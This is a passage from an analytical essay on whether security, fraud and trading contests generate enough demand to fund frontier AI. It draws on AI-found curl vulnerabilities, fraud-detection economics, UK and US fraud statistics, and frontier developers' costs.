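The best test of whether the search can finish is to search the same code again. This has been done several times with curl, a program that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, reported in May in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that Mythos had found a single vulnerability, but the later results were very different.

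| Date in 2026 | Search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May | Mythos | 1 flaw |
| June | AISLE and others | A record 18 flaws in one release |
| 24 August | Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security | Nothing more to report |
| Late August | AISLE | 29 reports, 6 of them soon confirmed as flaws |
| 15 September | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 1 serious flaw |
| 5 November | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 45 claimed flaws, 5 confirmed |

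According to AISLE (2026), the June flaws included the oldest ever reported in curl, so that one was already there when Mythos searched in May. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) describes the August comparison. (A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws.) AISLE has an interest in the result, but Stenberg had published the empty lists beforehand, and curl's maintainers decided which reports were real. All six flaws were low severity.

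The September flaw was one of the worst in curl for a long time. Luna Tong of Anthropic found it with the company's new scanning service, as Stenberg recounts in *A UAF turned RCE* (2026). Three weeks earlier, a search with Anthropic's own model had found no further flaws.

An empty list therefore means that one system, run in one way, has stopped finding flaws. This follows from Sanfilippo's argument, but it isn't clear that a better model got past the limit in August. AISLE seems to have done it with a different system, which would fit Fort's argument. Nobody has published how many tokens each search used, so AISLE may also simply have used more. The cause of the September result is just as unclear, because Anthropic doesn't appear to say which model its scanner uses.

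Curl's flaws aren't running out yet. In May, its developers projected publishing 55 for the whole of 2026. By 18 September they had published 45 and had at least 20 more waiting, according to Stenberg's weekly newsletter, *Daniel's week* (2026). They published another 24 in October and had 18 more pending in mid-November, which would bring the year's total to 87. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that AISLE alone accounts for 35 published flaws over about a year, more than any other group has ever found in curl.

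The severity of the flaws gives Holley's view more support. Of the 45 flaws that Anthropic's scanner reported in November, curl's maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs with no effect on security, three as not bugs and one as completely wrong (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). The maintainers had recently raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which explains some of these results, but the search does seem to have reached less serious flaws.

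Firefox hasn't reached that stage. In November, OpenAI said its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 previously undisclosed flaws, which Mozilla rated high severity (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). If all of them were already there in April, Mythos Preview's search for Firefox 150 found at most 180 of 261 high-severity flaws, or 69%. But some may be in newer code, and Mythos Preview may never have read the code that contained the rest, because Mozilla had directed the model at selected files and functions.

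Total counts for Firefox are harder to interpret. October's Firefox 159 fixed 167 security flaws, according to TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026). That is lower than April's count, but Mozilla has sped up its releases, so each one covers less time. It also now lists separately many flaws that it used to group together. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that such counts are an unreliable measure of security.

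There is less evidence for other software. AISLE found all 12 flaws fixed in one release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and some of the flaws it has found in OpenSSL were more than 25 years old. This shows how much earlier audits missed, but not how many flaws remain after a search with a frontier model. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, said in August that AISLE was getting similar results on Linux, but he gave no figures. GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 known flaws in the Linux kernel and built 948 working attacks, but reproducing known flaws doesn't reduce the number of unknown ones.

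### Adding fewer flaws

When AI writes code, it may add more flaws, which raises n, or flaws that are harder to find, which lowers f. Holley warns that as developers use more AI, code may become too complex for people to understand, and flaws may grow more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. Curl has had a steep rise in contributions made partly with AI, and Stenberg suspects that some contributors don't understand what they are submitting. One of Anthropic's November reports had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

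The same tools can also catch flaws before release. Mozilla planned to check each change to Firefox as developers submit it, and AISLE already does this for OpenSSL and curl. If AI doubled the number of new flaws but these checks caught half of them, n would stay the same. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent some common flaws, including the use of a piece of memory after the program has given it up. Curl's serious flaw in September was of this kind, and Stenberg thinks a memory-safe language would probably have prevented it. But curl is written in C, and Stenberg won't rewrite it. A rewrite would be an enormous job and would introduce new problems, and curl runs on many more kinds of machine than Rust does. Mozilla can't stop to rewrite decades of C++ either. AI agents could make rewriting much easier, but a new language wouldn't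 remove mistakes in a program's logic. Judging by their titles, only one of AISLE's six August flaws in curl was a memory error. The others include a cookie rule that an attacker could get around with a tab character.

A machine-checked proof can go further because it shows that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. For the part of the program the proof covers, f is effectively one. But the specification can be wrong or incomplete. A proof would have caught the cookie flaw only if someone had specified how the program should treat a tab.

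Design changes can block a kind of attack without anyone finding each flaw. Researchers had escaped Firefox's restricted processes several times by altering the templates from which JavaScript builds objects. Mozilla froze those templates by default. When its engineers read the logs of their AI searches, they saw that the models had repeatedly tried this attack and failed.

### Too many reports to repair

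A flaw stays in the program until somebody repairs it. Suppose developers can repair only 15 flaws per release and introduce 20 new ones. The total then grows by five per release, however good the search is, and more of the flaws are already known.

Deciding whether a vulnerability report to curl is right takes hours or days, while fixing the flaw is usually quick, according to Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). Better reports take longer to assess because maintainers can't dismiss them at a glance. In October, curl received about ten reports a day for a time. At half a day each, assessing them would take five people working full time.

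Several researchers often report the same flaw, and repairs lead to more reports because as soon as curl publishes a fix, people use AI to look for similar mistakes elsewhere or for gaps in the fix. A few of the repairs suggested in Anthropic's November reports were almost exactly right, but for most of the problems a person still had to read an overlong report and write the fix. Thirteen days after the reports arrived, 11 of the 41 real problems had still not been fixed.

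Over 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and others sorted reports, tested fixes and managed releases. Few open-source projects can call on nearly that many people. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups under Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for Mythos Preview. Projects can use the credits to have a model draft repairs, but not to pay maintainers to check them.

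Because it is short of people, curl has since 26 October asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that more volunteers can help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the flaws, but says the maintainers are overloaded and see no end to the reports.

Anthropic runs its scanner on its own machines, so curl doesn't pay for the tokens. Even so, Stenberg may leave the programme if it keeps producing such trivial findings. More capable AI does little for a maintainer who has no time to read its reports. But Stenberg also thinks somebody else would probably have found and reported the same flaws if curl hadn't asked for the scan.

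## Payment fraud and the detection of forged voices, faces and documents

Fraudsters invent new tricks when the old ones stop working, so banks can't hope to run out of fraud the way software developers can hope to run low on flaws. Fraud has a long public record of losses, which shows how this kind of contest develops over many years.

### Scoring a payment in a tenth of a second

When somebody pays by card online, software decides whether to allow the payment. The payments company Stripe uses a detector called Radar, which turns hundreds of signals, such as the card details, the device and past purchases, into a risk score, according to Stripe's *AI for fraud detection*. ByteByteGo's *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms* reports that Radar has about a tenth of a second to do this. Stripe later learns which accepted payments were fraudulent and retrains the detector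 on them.

Fraudsters also learn from the results of their attempts. Someone who has bought a thousand stolen card numbers may make small purchases to see which cards still work, a practice called card testing. If a detector stops 95% of attempts and judges each one independently, a fraudster who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Real detectors flag repetition, so fraudsters vary their approach. "Crooks are constantly changing methods," Stripe's Emily Sands said in American Banker's *How Stripe 'teaches' tech to beat the payments fraud exam*.

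### A game between a filter and a spammer

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled this kind of contest as a game. They tested the model on spam, for which data are easy to get, but named fraud detection as another example of such a contest.

Their filter gives each word a number, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in ordinary mail. In outline, it blocks a message when

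Σ log[P(word | spam)/P(word | ordinary mail)] > T,

where T is a threshold that depends on how costly it is to block an ordinary message. The spammer looks for the cheapest changes that bring the sum below T, and makes them only if they cost less than getting the message through is worth. In one experiment, adding a word cost 1 and getting a message through was worth 20, so the spammer could afford up to 20 innocent words.

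| Filter and spammer | Spam missed, out of 481 | Ordinary mail blocked, out of 2,412 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard filter, unaltered spam | 94 | 2 |
| Standard filter, spammer adds words | 481 | 2 |
| Filter that expects the added words | 93 | 0 |

The third filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer could have disguised as the one received. This calculation depends on the spammer's costs and methods, which a real bank can only guess at. Dalvi and colleagues also assume that the spammer doesn't anticipate the new filter.

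As the game between the spammer and the spam filter continued, the filter learned to treat the words the spammer had added as signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them. The filter then stopped associating those words with spam, and the spammer went back to them. The filter's performance alternated between two levels for as long as the game ran. Both sides kept adapting, but neither needed a more capable method, so a contest can be permanent without creating permanent demand for better AI.

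### How quickly detectors lose accuracy

Few companies publish how their own detectors decline. *SHERLOCK* (2025) followed an e-commerce risk system through 90 days of live use. The system retrained on new expert-labelled cases whenever its seven-day average performance fell 5% from the level reached after the last update. After a retraining on day 32, performance rose for about a week and settled at 86%. The next retraining took it to a peak of 87%. Fresh examples were thus enough to restore performance, without a new generation of models.

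*Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a much larger change in a detector that a payment system was already using. With a target of catching 80% of fraud, what appears to be the detector's precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, fell from 61% in April to 19% in May. If that reading is right, the detector went from flagging about 0.6 honest payments for each fraud it caught to more than four.

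But precision also falls when fraud becomes rarer, even if the detector works as well as before. The ratio of fraudulent to honest payments would have had to fall more than sixfold to explain the whole drop in precision. That is a large fall for one month, but fraud comes in waves, so the drop in precision isn't a clean measure of how much the detector got worse.

Retraining doesn't always fully restore a fraud detector's performance. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested anomaly detectors on a benchmark divided into four successive periods. Their F1 score, which combines precision with the share of fraud caught, fell by 24% to 30% between the first period and the last. Retrained models did better than the original throughout but still declined. The benchmark can't show how much of the decline came from fraudsters adapting rather than from other changes in the data.

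### What a new generation of models adds

The best evidence that more capable AI renews an advantage over fraudsters comes from Stripe. In 2025, Stripe announced a "foundation model" trained on tens of billions of transactions. Its earlier models had reduced card testing by 80% over two years. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, the new model raised the detection rate for card-testing attacks on large businesses from 59% to 97%.

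These are Stripe's own figures for one kind of attack, and they don't include the number of legitimate payments the model blocked. Stripe also described the improvement as coming "practically overnight", so fraudsters had little time to respond. The detection rate a year later would be better evidence of how long the advantage lasts.

Stripe used a method borrowed from language models to build a specialised model that treats payments as a distinct kind of data. The trade site The Stack reported that the company didn't know beforehand whether this would work. To judge a payment, the model needs the recent history of the buyer, card, device and merchant, which a frontier developer doesn't normally have. Stripe says that models which also use a merchant's own records, such as customers' loyalty status, catch at least 15% more fraud for early users without more false alarms.

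*SR-Fraud* (2026) tested general-purpose language models on payment fraud. In each of three families of closed models, the newer release caught a smaller share of fraud than the older one. A smaller model that the researchers trained further and ran themselves performed nearly as well as their best system built on a commercial model, and could check about 1.1 million payments a day on a single GPU.

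That small model answered about 13 requests a second while handling ten at a time, or roughly 0.8 seconds per request. This is too slow for a decision needed within a tenth of a second, but it would be fast enough for a second check of suspicious orders before a shop sends the goods. So the claim that the contest needs frontier models looks weak for card payments, as it did for trading firms' specialised models.

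### How much fraud is worth stopping

A firm should improve its card fraud detector only until another dollar of spending reduces losses from fraud and wrongly refused sales by less than a dollar. It could eliminate card fraud by refusing every card, but it would lose all its card sales.

Because fraud is rare, wrongly refused sales matter a great deal. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a detector catches 90% of frauds but refuses 1% of honest payments. Out of 100,000 payments, it catches 90 of the 100 frauds and refuses 999 honest payments, or about 11 for every fraud caught.

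Suppose each missed fraud costs the firm $100 and each honest customer it turns away costs $5 in lost profit. The table shows what happens as better detectors repeatedly halve both kinds of error.

| Detector | Frauds missed | Honest payments refused | Cost of both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 999 | $5,995 |
| Half the errors | 5 | about 500 | about $3,000 |
| A quarter | 2.5 | about 250 | about $1,500 |
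| An eighth | 1.25 | about 125 | about $750 |

The first halving is worth 3 cents per payment, the second 1.5 cents and the third less than 1 cent. Even a perfect detector would be worth only 6 cents more per payment than the original. If each halving adds 2 cents to the cost of checking a payment, the firm should buy only the first.

The firm should also knowingly accept some risky payments. If L is the loss from a fraud and m the cost of refusing an honest customer, refusing a payment pays off only when its chance of being fraudulent is above

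m/(L + m).

With the figures above, this is 4.8%, so the firm should accept a payment that has a 4% chance of being fraudulent.

This limits how much the firm will spend each year, but it has to keep spending because fraudsters adapt. The limit can rise if attacks become more common or more costly. PYMNTS's *Fraud Becomes a Bigger Cost of Running a Neobank* (2026) reports that digital-only banks are spending far more on prevention even as their fraud losses keep rising. Either those banks haven't reached the point where more detection stops being worthwhile, or fraudsters keep moving that point.

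### A decade of British card fraud

If firms tolerate some fraud, losses should level off as a share of card spending instead of falling towards zero. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banks' trade association, gives ten years of figures.

| Year | Loss per £100 spent on cards | Total card losses | Cases | Fraud prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 8.4p | £618 million | 1.8 million | £986 million |
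| 2019 | 8.4p | £621 million | 2.7 million | £1,008 million |
| 2022 | 6.0p | £556 million | 2.7 million | £974 million |
| 2025 | 5.7p | £595 million | 3.8 million | £1,333 million |

Losses per £100 fell by about a third, almost entirely between 2019 and 2022. They have hardly changed since, although detectors and fraudsters' tools have both improved. Banks may have reached a level of fraud that isn't worth reducing, or they may be trying as hard as they can and only just keeping up. The loss figures would look the same in either case, so they can't show which explanation is right.

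Banks stopped 61% of attempted card fraud in 2016 and 69% in 2025. Fraudsters responded by stealing less from more people. The number of cases doubled, while the average loss fell from about £340 to £158. UK Finance attributes the smaller losses partly to one-time passcodes, which customers must enter to approve a payment.

### When victims send the money themselves

Stopping more card fraud may have encouraged criminals to persuade people to send money themselves. British banks call this authorised push payment fraud. It cost £576 million in 2025, 19% more than in 2024. In the first half of 2026 these losses rose 22% from a year earlier to £316 million, while losses from payments that customers hadn't authorised fell 2%, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

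American losses are rising as well. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) received reports of about $16 billion in losses to fraud of all kinds in 2025, a record and about 25% more than the year before. The agency says this is only a fraction of actual losses because many victims never report them (The Spokesman-Review, *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*). The number of people reporting losses of $100,000 or more rose sharply.

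People who complained to the FBI reported losing $8.6 billion to investment scams in 2025 and $282 million to card and cheque fraud. These figures exaggerate the difference, because people whose cards are misused usually go to their bank instead of the FBI. Even so, most of the growth in fraud seems to be in payments that card-fraud detection doesn't cover.

These scams are hard for a bank to detect because the customer wants to make the payment. UK Finance says that investment scams often begin with small payments that look normal, and that victims who trust the recipient tend to ignore warnings. Even a more accurate model for scoring payments has little evidence to distinguish these payments from legitimate ones.

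It isn't clear how much of the increase comes from AI. The FBI counted AI-related losses separately for the first time in 2025, and they came to $893 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* puts total losses to online fraud at $17.7 billion, so AI-related losses were about 5% of the total. The FBI warns that the AI figure may be too low, and victims often can't tell whether a message or voice came from a machine.

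### Why detectors miss newer forgeries

Banks that open accounts online often ask for a photograph of an identity document and a live picture of the applicant's face. Criminals now use deepfakes (images, video or audio that AI has made or altered) to get past these checks. In a foreword to the UK Finance report, two companies that sell fraud detection also describe "selfie injections", in which a criminal feeds a forged picture into the bank's app in place of the camera's image.

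A detector trained on fakes from one generator may learn the traces that generator leaves, and a newer generator may leave different ones. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters by running publicly available detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated in 2024. On a standard measure of how well a detector separates fakes from genuine items, scores were 50% lower for video than on older test sets, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images. Commercial detectors, and detectors the researchers retrained on the new material, did better but still fell short of human forensic analysts.

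Both the forgeries and the detectors have changed since 2024, so these numbers are weak evidence of how well today's products work. But the reason for the decline still applies. A forger who can download a detector, or buy access to it, can keep altering a fake until it passes. The forger is then in much the same position as Dalvi and colleagues' spammer, who knew exactly how the filter worked.

British loss figures suggest that forged voices haven't yet made impersonation more profitable, though impersonation is an obvious use for them. Losses to people posing as bank staff or police fell to £55.5 million in 2025, the lowest since 2020, and losses to people posing as a company's chief executive were only £5.6 million. In the United States, however, losses to people posing as businesses rose from $866 million to nearly $1 billion, and losses to people posing as officials rose from $789 million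 to about $920 million. None of these figures separates fraud that used cloned voices from ordinary phone fraud.

One likely reason for the British decline is that banks compare the name a customer enters with the name on the receiving account. This check can still work against a perfect imitation of the boss's voice, because the imitation doesn't change the name on the criminal's account.

### Checks that don't depend on spotting the fake

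A company can avoid relying on deepfake detection by confirming payment requests through a separate channel. If a clerk gets a video call in which the finance director asks for an urgent transfer, the clerk can hang up and call the director back on the number in the company's records. Better deepfakes don't make this check less effective unless the criminal has also taken over that phone line.

Chip cards show how effective such a change can be. A criminal can copy a card's magnetic stripe, but the chip holds a secret key and uses it to produce a new code for each payment. UK Finance credits the worldwide spread of chips for a decline in counterfeit cards that began in 2008. Losses fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025. Most of the remaining losses come from countries that don't yet use chips.

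One-time passcodes have been less effective, because criminals persuade people to read them out, then use them to buy something or to add the victim's card to a digital wallet. A passkey is a cryptographic key that stays on the customer's device and works only with the genuine website. It would prevent this fraud because there is no code to read out, but it would not stop a customer who has decided to send money to a fraudster.

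Digital signatures have a similar limit. A camera or a government office can sign an image or a document so that anyone can check where it came from and whether somebody has altered it. This would make it harder to open an account with a forged passport. But most genuine pictures and recordings have no signature, so a missing signature is little evidence of forgery, and a signature can't show that what a person says is true.

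Slowing a payment down can help when the victim is making it willingly. British bank staff learn to recognise customers who may be falling for a scam and to call the police. UK Finance says that this saved £58.8 million in 2025. In one case, two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 came back to withdraw another £15,000 while the two roofers waited outside in a van, and police arrested the roofers. Britain also lets banks delay suspicious electronic payments, but the consultancy Frontier Economics did not measure the effect of these delays when it evaluated the country's fraud rules for the regulator.

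### Making banks pay for scams

Until October 2024, British banks could often refuse to reimburse victims of authorised payment fraud. They must now reimburse most victims, up to £85,000 per claim, and the bank that receives the money pays half. Receiving banks, which used to lose nothing when criminals opened accounts with them, now have a reason to look for those accounts.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the value of these scams was about 21%, or £73 million a year, lower in the first year of the duty than in 2023. The largest falls came at banks that had the most fraud before, which suggests the duty was partly responsible. But it applied to every bank at once, so there was no comparison group. Banks' costs for prevention, handling claims and administration rose by £44 million to £56 million a year, or 60p to 77p for each £1 of scams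 avoided. Further improvements won't be worth making if they cost much more than that for each £1 avoided.

The finding seems to contradict UK Finance's report that losses rose in 2025. Frontier Economics explains that it counts a scam when it happens, whereas UK Finance counts it when the bank closes the claim. Victims of investment scams can take years to realise they were defrauded, so many of the 2025 claims would be for scams from before the duty. This explanation becomes less convincing as time passes, and UK Finance's figures were still rising quickly in the first half of 2026.

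Some of the fraud may have moved to payments that the duty doesn't cover. The consumer group Which? (2026) points to sharp increases in scams that use international transfers or transfers between customers of the same bank. The duty also doesn't cover payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

Frontier Economics found that this liability rule seems to have strengthened the commercial case for anti-fraud technology. The rule increased the loss that a bank could avoid, and so the amount worth spending on detection, without any change in what AI could do.

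More general AI would probably help most with analysing the conversation before the payment. Recognising a romance or investment scam from weeks of messages takes a broad understanding of people and language, and fraudsters can change their story whenever a detector starts to flag it. A frontier model might well do this better than a payments model, but banks don't have the messages. According to UK Finance, 66% of authorised payment scams begin online and another 17% through telecoms companies, but neither online platforms nor telecoms companies have to reimburse victims.

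UK Finance wants the companies that carry the messages to share the cost, which would benefit its members and give those companies more reason to pay for better detection. In a trial with one large platform, sharing intelligence increased the detection of fraudulent adverts by 30%.

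## How large adversarial demand is beside the cost of frontier AI

Banks, trading firms and companies under attack will probably keep paying for better tools as long as their opponents keep improving. The fourth premise, that the prize is large enough to matter to frontier developers, also requires that enough of that money reaches them.

### What it costs to stay at the frontier

Anthropic had to publish its accounts in the autumn of 2026, before it could sell shares to the public, so outsiders can see roughly what it costs to compete at the frontier of AI. From July to September it took in $17.0 billion and had operating expenses of $17.5 billion, up from $10.6 billion in the previous quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The expenses include $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without them,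 Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $62 billion a year.

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, more than half of its operating expenses (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*). It has also committed to spending about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on compute (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), or about $45 billion a year on average.

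Part of the $62 billion pays for running models for customers, and Anthropic would save that part if the customers left. This makes only a limited difference to the revenue it needs, because the company roughly breaks even. Suppose half of the $62 billion goes on serving customers. Serving them then costs 46 cents per dollar of revenue, and the other 54 cents must cover the remaining $31 billion, so Anthropic needs about $57 billion in revenue. Even if serving customers takes 80% of the total, it needs $46 billion.

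Other developers' costs are harder to determine. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had revenue of $13 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, and close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. If three developers each spent as much as Anthropic does now, together they would need about $186 billion a year.

### Prizes and budgets

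A budget, unlike a prize, is what contestants spend on all their staff and tools. Only part of it goes to frontier models, so comparing either figure directly with Anthropic's costs would exaggerate the demand.

Jane Street and JPMorgan together made about $75 billion in trading revenue in 2025, of which Jane Street made $39.6 billion, based on Bloomberg Law's figures. This is a crude measure of the money at stake in trading, because it includes Jane Street's gains on private companies and leaves out every other trading firm. Trading revenue already includes the $5 billion a year at stake in races to trade on stale quotes, so adding that would count it twice.

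The FBI's fraud total of $17.7 billion is the amount criminals got, which is less than they tried to get. In British card fraud in 2025, criminals tried to take about 3.2 times what they got. If the same ratio held for the fraud reported to the FBI, criminals would have tried to take about $57 billion. That figure covers mostly American fraud, and only the part that victims reported.

For cyber security, $200 billion a year is a round assumption about what the world's defenders spend. It covers analysts, consultants and firewalls as well as AI.

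### Working the test

The demand that a contest creates for frontier models is

V · d · f,

where V is the prize, d is the share of it that contestants use up in competing, and f is the share of that spending that goes on frontier models. A budget is already spending, so for cyber security only f applies. The premise holds if the total exceeds the yearly cost of staying at the frontier.

The table sets d at 80%, the contest model's value for five equal rivals. This assumption favors the argument, since Jane Street and its competitors seem to keep a good deal of profit.

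| Field | Spending on the contest | Demand if f is 1% | If f is 5% | If f is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | $60 billion | $0.6 billion | $3.0 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Fraud | $46 billion | $0.5 billion | $2.3 billion | $9.1 billion |
| Cyber security | $200 billion | $2.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $40.0 billion |
| Total | $306 billion | $3.1 billion | $15.3 billion | $61.1 billion |
| Share of Anthropic's yearly cost | | 5% | 25% | 98% |

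On these figures, adversarial customers could support one developer of Anthropic's size if they spent a fifth of their money on its models. They would have to spend about three-fifths to support three developers of that size.

The result depends mostly on f, which could plausibly be anywhere from less than 1% to more than 10%. That range alone changes the result more than tenfold. By comparison, with f at 5%, raising d from 50% to 90% increases the total only from $13 billion to $16 billion. The size of the prizes matters more than d, because the world's trading and fraud are both larger than the figures used here. But even if the trading prize were four times as big, f would have to be about 13% to pay for one developer.

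For trading, the evidence suggests the low end. If every Jane Street employee spent $200 on tokens each working day, the total would be about 0.6% of the spending on competing assumed for the firm in the table. Reaching 20% would take more than $7,000 per employee per working day, or 36 times as much. An increase that large is conceivable, since Man Group's token use rose 86-fold between January and July, though presumably from a low base and at falling prices.

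Demand from security may have more room to grow. AISI's simulated network attack might cost about $425 per attempt with an expensive model. If 100,000 companies each ran one such attack against themselves every day, they would spend $15.5 billion a year, or about 8% of the assumed budget. They would also need staff to repair the flaws these attacks exposed, which curl's maintainers are already struggling to do.

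The cost of staying at the frontier also changes. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Anthropic's yearly rate of spending rose by nearly half, excluding donation charges. The money at stake in trading or fraud doesn't grow that fast. But a developer stays at the frontier by matching its rivals, and if other customers stopped paying for better models, every developer would have less to spend. Anthropic was already a frontier developer in the third quarter of 2025, when its revenue was only $1.4 billion, although investors were covering some of its costs. Adversarial demand of $15 billion a year couldn't support today's spending, but it might well support slower progress at a smaller scale.

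### What buyers choose

When customers can easily switch between models, they buy most of their tokens from models other than the best one. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many companies' models. Between November 2025 and May 2026, about 84% of the tokens came from models that scored more than 10% below the week's best on a standard index of ability. The share from models near the frontier fell from 17.5% to 14.6% over that period.

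In one week of August, six models accounted for 80% of the volume. Their average score was about 77% of the frontier's, and they cost $0.50 per million tokens, compared with $20 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

OpenRouter is an unusual sample because it leaves out customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Tunguz also counted only the most popular models there. Vontobel's *Open vs. closed models* cites an estimate by researchers at MIT Sloan and Georgia Tech that closed models still handle about 80% of the world's tokens. On OpenRouter, open-weight models handle most of the tokens but bring in a small part of the money.

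Frontier models could bring in most of developers' revenue even if cheaper models produced most of the tokens. Suppose 84% of tokens came from cheaper models at $0.50 per million and the other 16% came from frontier models at $20 per million. The frontier models would bring in 88% of the revenue, or 79% if their price were $10 per million.

Data from Ramp, a company that handles other firms' expenses, show that a month after its launch, Fable 5 accounted for 6% of the Anthropic tokens that Ramp's customers bought and 11% of their spending with Anthropic. Most of the money went to Anthropic's cheaper models, some of which are also close to the frontier. OpenAI's most expensive mainline model had a larger share, at about a quarter of OpenAI's tokens.

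Fortune (2026) reported that frontier models' share of usage fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September, and that the top 1% of spenders provide about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue. Those firms matter far more to the argument than the typical customer, but it isn't known how many of them are in trading, security or fraud prevention.

According to Rijo, Anthropic had about 250 customers that each brought in more than $10 million over the previous year. If ten trading firms with Jane Street's headcount each spent $200 per employee per day on tokens, together they would bring in $1.75 billion a year. That is less than 3% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, so the 250 customers must include many firms with other reasons to buy.

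Some firms in adversarial businesses also try to save money on AI. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange and so a natural target for thieves, sends requests to cheaper models where it can. The software company Lindy moved all its work from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek's and reported better results on many of its main tasks (Tunguz). Tunguz thinks the best model is still worth its price both in security design and in a task with no opponent, planning the structure of large software systems.

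In *The frontier is not for everyone*, the trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) expects frontier use to become concentrated in a narrow group of companies. They would need enough money to pay for the compute, researchers who can use it well, and a business in which solving a hard problem pays off on a large scale. Trading fits that description, but so does drug discovery, where a better model can be very valuable even if no rival has one. The firm also compares AI developers to airlines, whose service can be indispensable while competition and high capital costs keep profits thin.

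### Longer tasks instead of opponents

If adversarial customers provide so little of the money, something else must explain why developers keep racing. *The Power Game* (2026), an anonymous working draft, offers an explanation in which no customer has an opponent. It treats a task as a chain of steps, all of which have to succeed. If λ is the rate of failure per step, a model completes a task of n steps with probability

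e^(−λn).

Households use AI for a fixed set of everyday tasks. Once a model almost always completes those, household use reaches saturation. Producers can choose what to attempt, so they respond to a more reliable model by giving it longer tasks. If a finished task is worth b · n^a, where a is how strongly value rises with length, a producer chooses the n that maximises

b · n^a · e^(−λn).

The best task length is a/λ, so a model that fails a tenth as often should be given tasks ten times as long. The table compares a ten-step household task with a task of the best length for a producer when a is 1, meaning a task twice as long is worth twice as much.

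| Failures per step | Household task completed | Producer's best task | Value to the producer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 100 steps | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 1,000 steps | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 10,000 steps | 100 |

The first improvement gives the household nine percentage points and the second less than one, but each multiplies the producer's value by ten.

This holds only if there is always a longer task worth paying for. If the most valuable project in a business takes 5,000 steps, the producer eventually stops needing better models, as the household does. The draft also assumes that failure costs the producer nothing. In the table, the producer's best task fails 63% of the time, however good the model is. A company that had to clean up after each failure would choose shorter tasks.

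The second part of the draft concerns two equally capable laboratories. They will not both forgo training a better model, because if neither trained one, either could gain by training slightly more than the other. The benefit of a small lead rises in proportion to the amount of training, x, while the cost rises with x². For example, if the benefit is x and the cost is x²/2, training of 0.1 brings in 0.1 and costs 0.005.

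They might do so if training came only in large steps. With the same numbers, a laboratory that had to choose between 0 and 3 would gain 3 and pay 4.5 by moving to 3, so it would stay at 0. The draft calls this an artefact of dividing the choices too coarsely, but real training may be that coarse. Tunguz describes a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which the laboratory has to recover by attracting enough customers. The result also doesn't show how much the laboratories would train, and a race could continue at a small fraction of today's cost.

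More demand for training may not lead to much more training. In the draft's model, the supply of compute is fixed, and households spend a constant amount on the compute that training doesn't use. If training takes half of all compute, the rental price is twice what it would be with no training. If it takes 90%, the price is ten times as high, and most of the extra money goes to the owners of the chips.

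The draft also works out when a leading laboratory would refuse to sell access to its model. Let g be its lead in capability over the buyer and E what the buyer would spend. The seller's profit on the sale is

E · (1 − e^(−ag)).

If the leader's model is worth twice as much as the buyer's own, the seller keeps half of what the buyer spends as profit. If it is worth only 10% more, the seller keeps about 9%. But the buyer may learn from using the model and catch up. If the leader expected to lose $20 million this way on a $100 million sale, it would sell when the profit was $50 million and refuse when it was only $9 million. A leader is therefore most likely to refuse when its lead is small. Once far ahead, it may start selling again if extending its lead further is worth little.

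None of these results comes from data. The draft includes a three-period calculation, described as "not a calibration", to check that a computer can solve the game. Testing the theory would require data on the prices laboratories charge for access and the length of the tasks their models can complete, as well as a way to account for sales the laboratories refuse to make.

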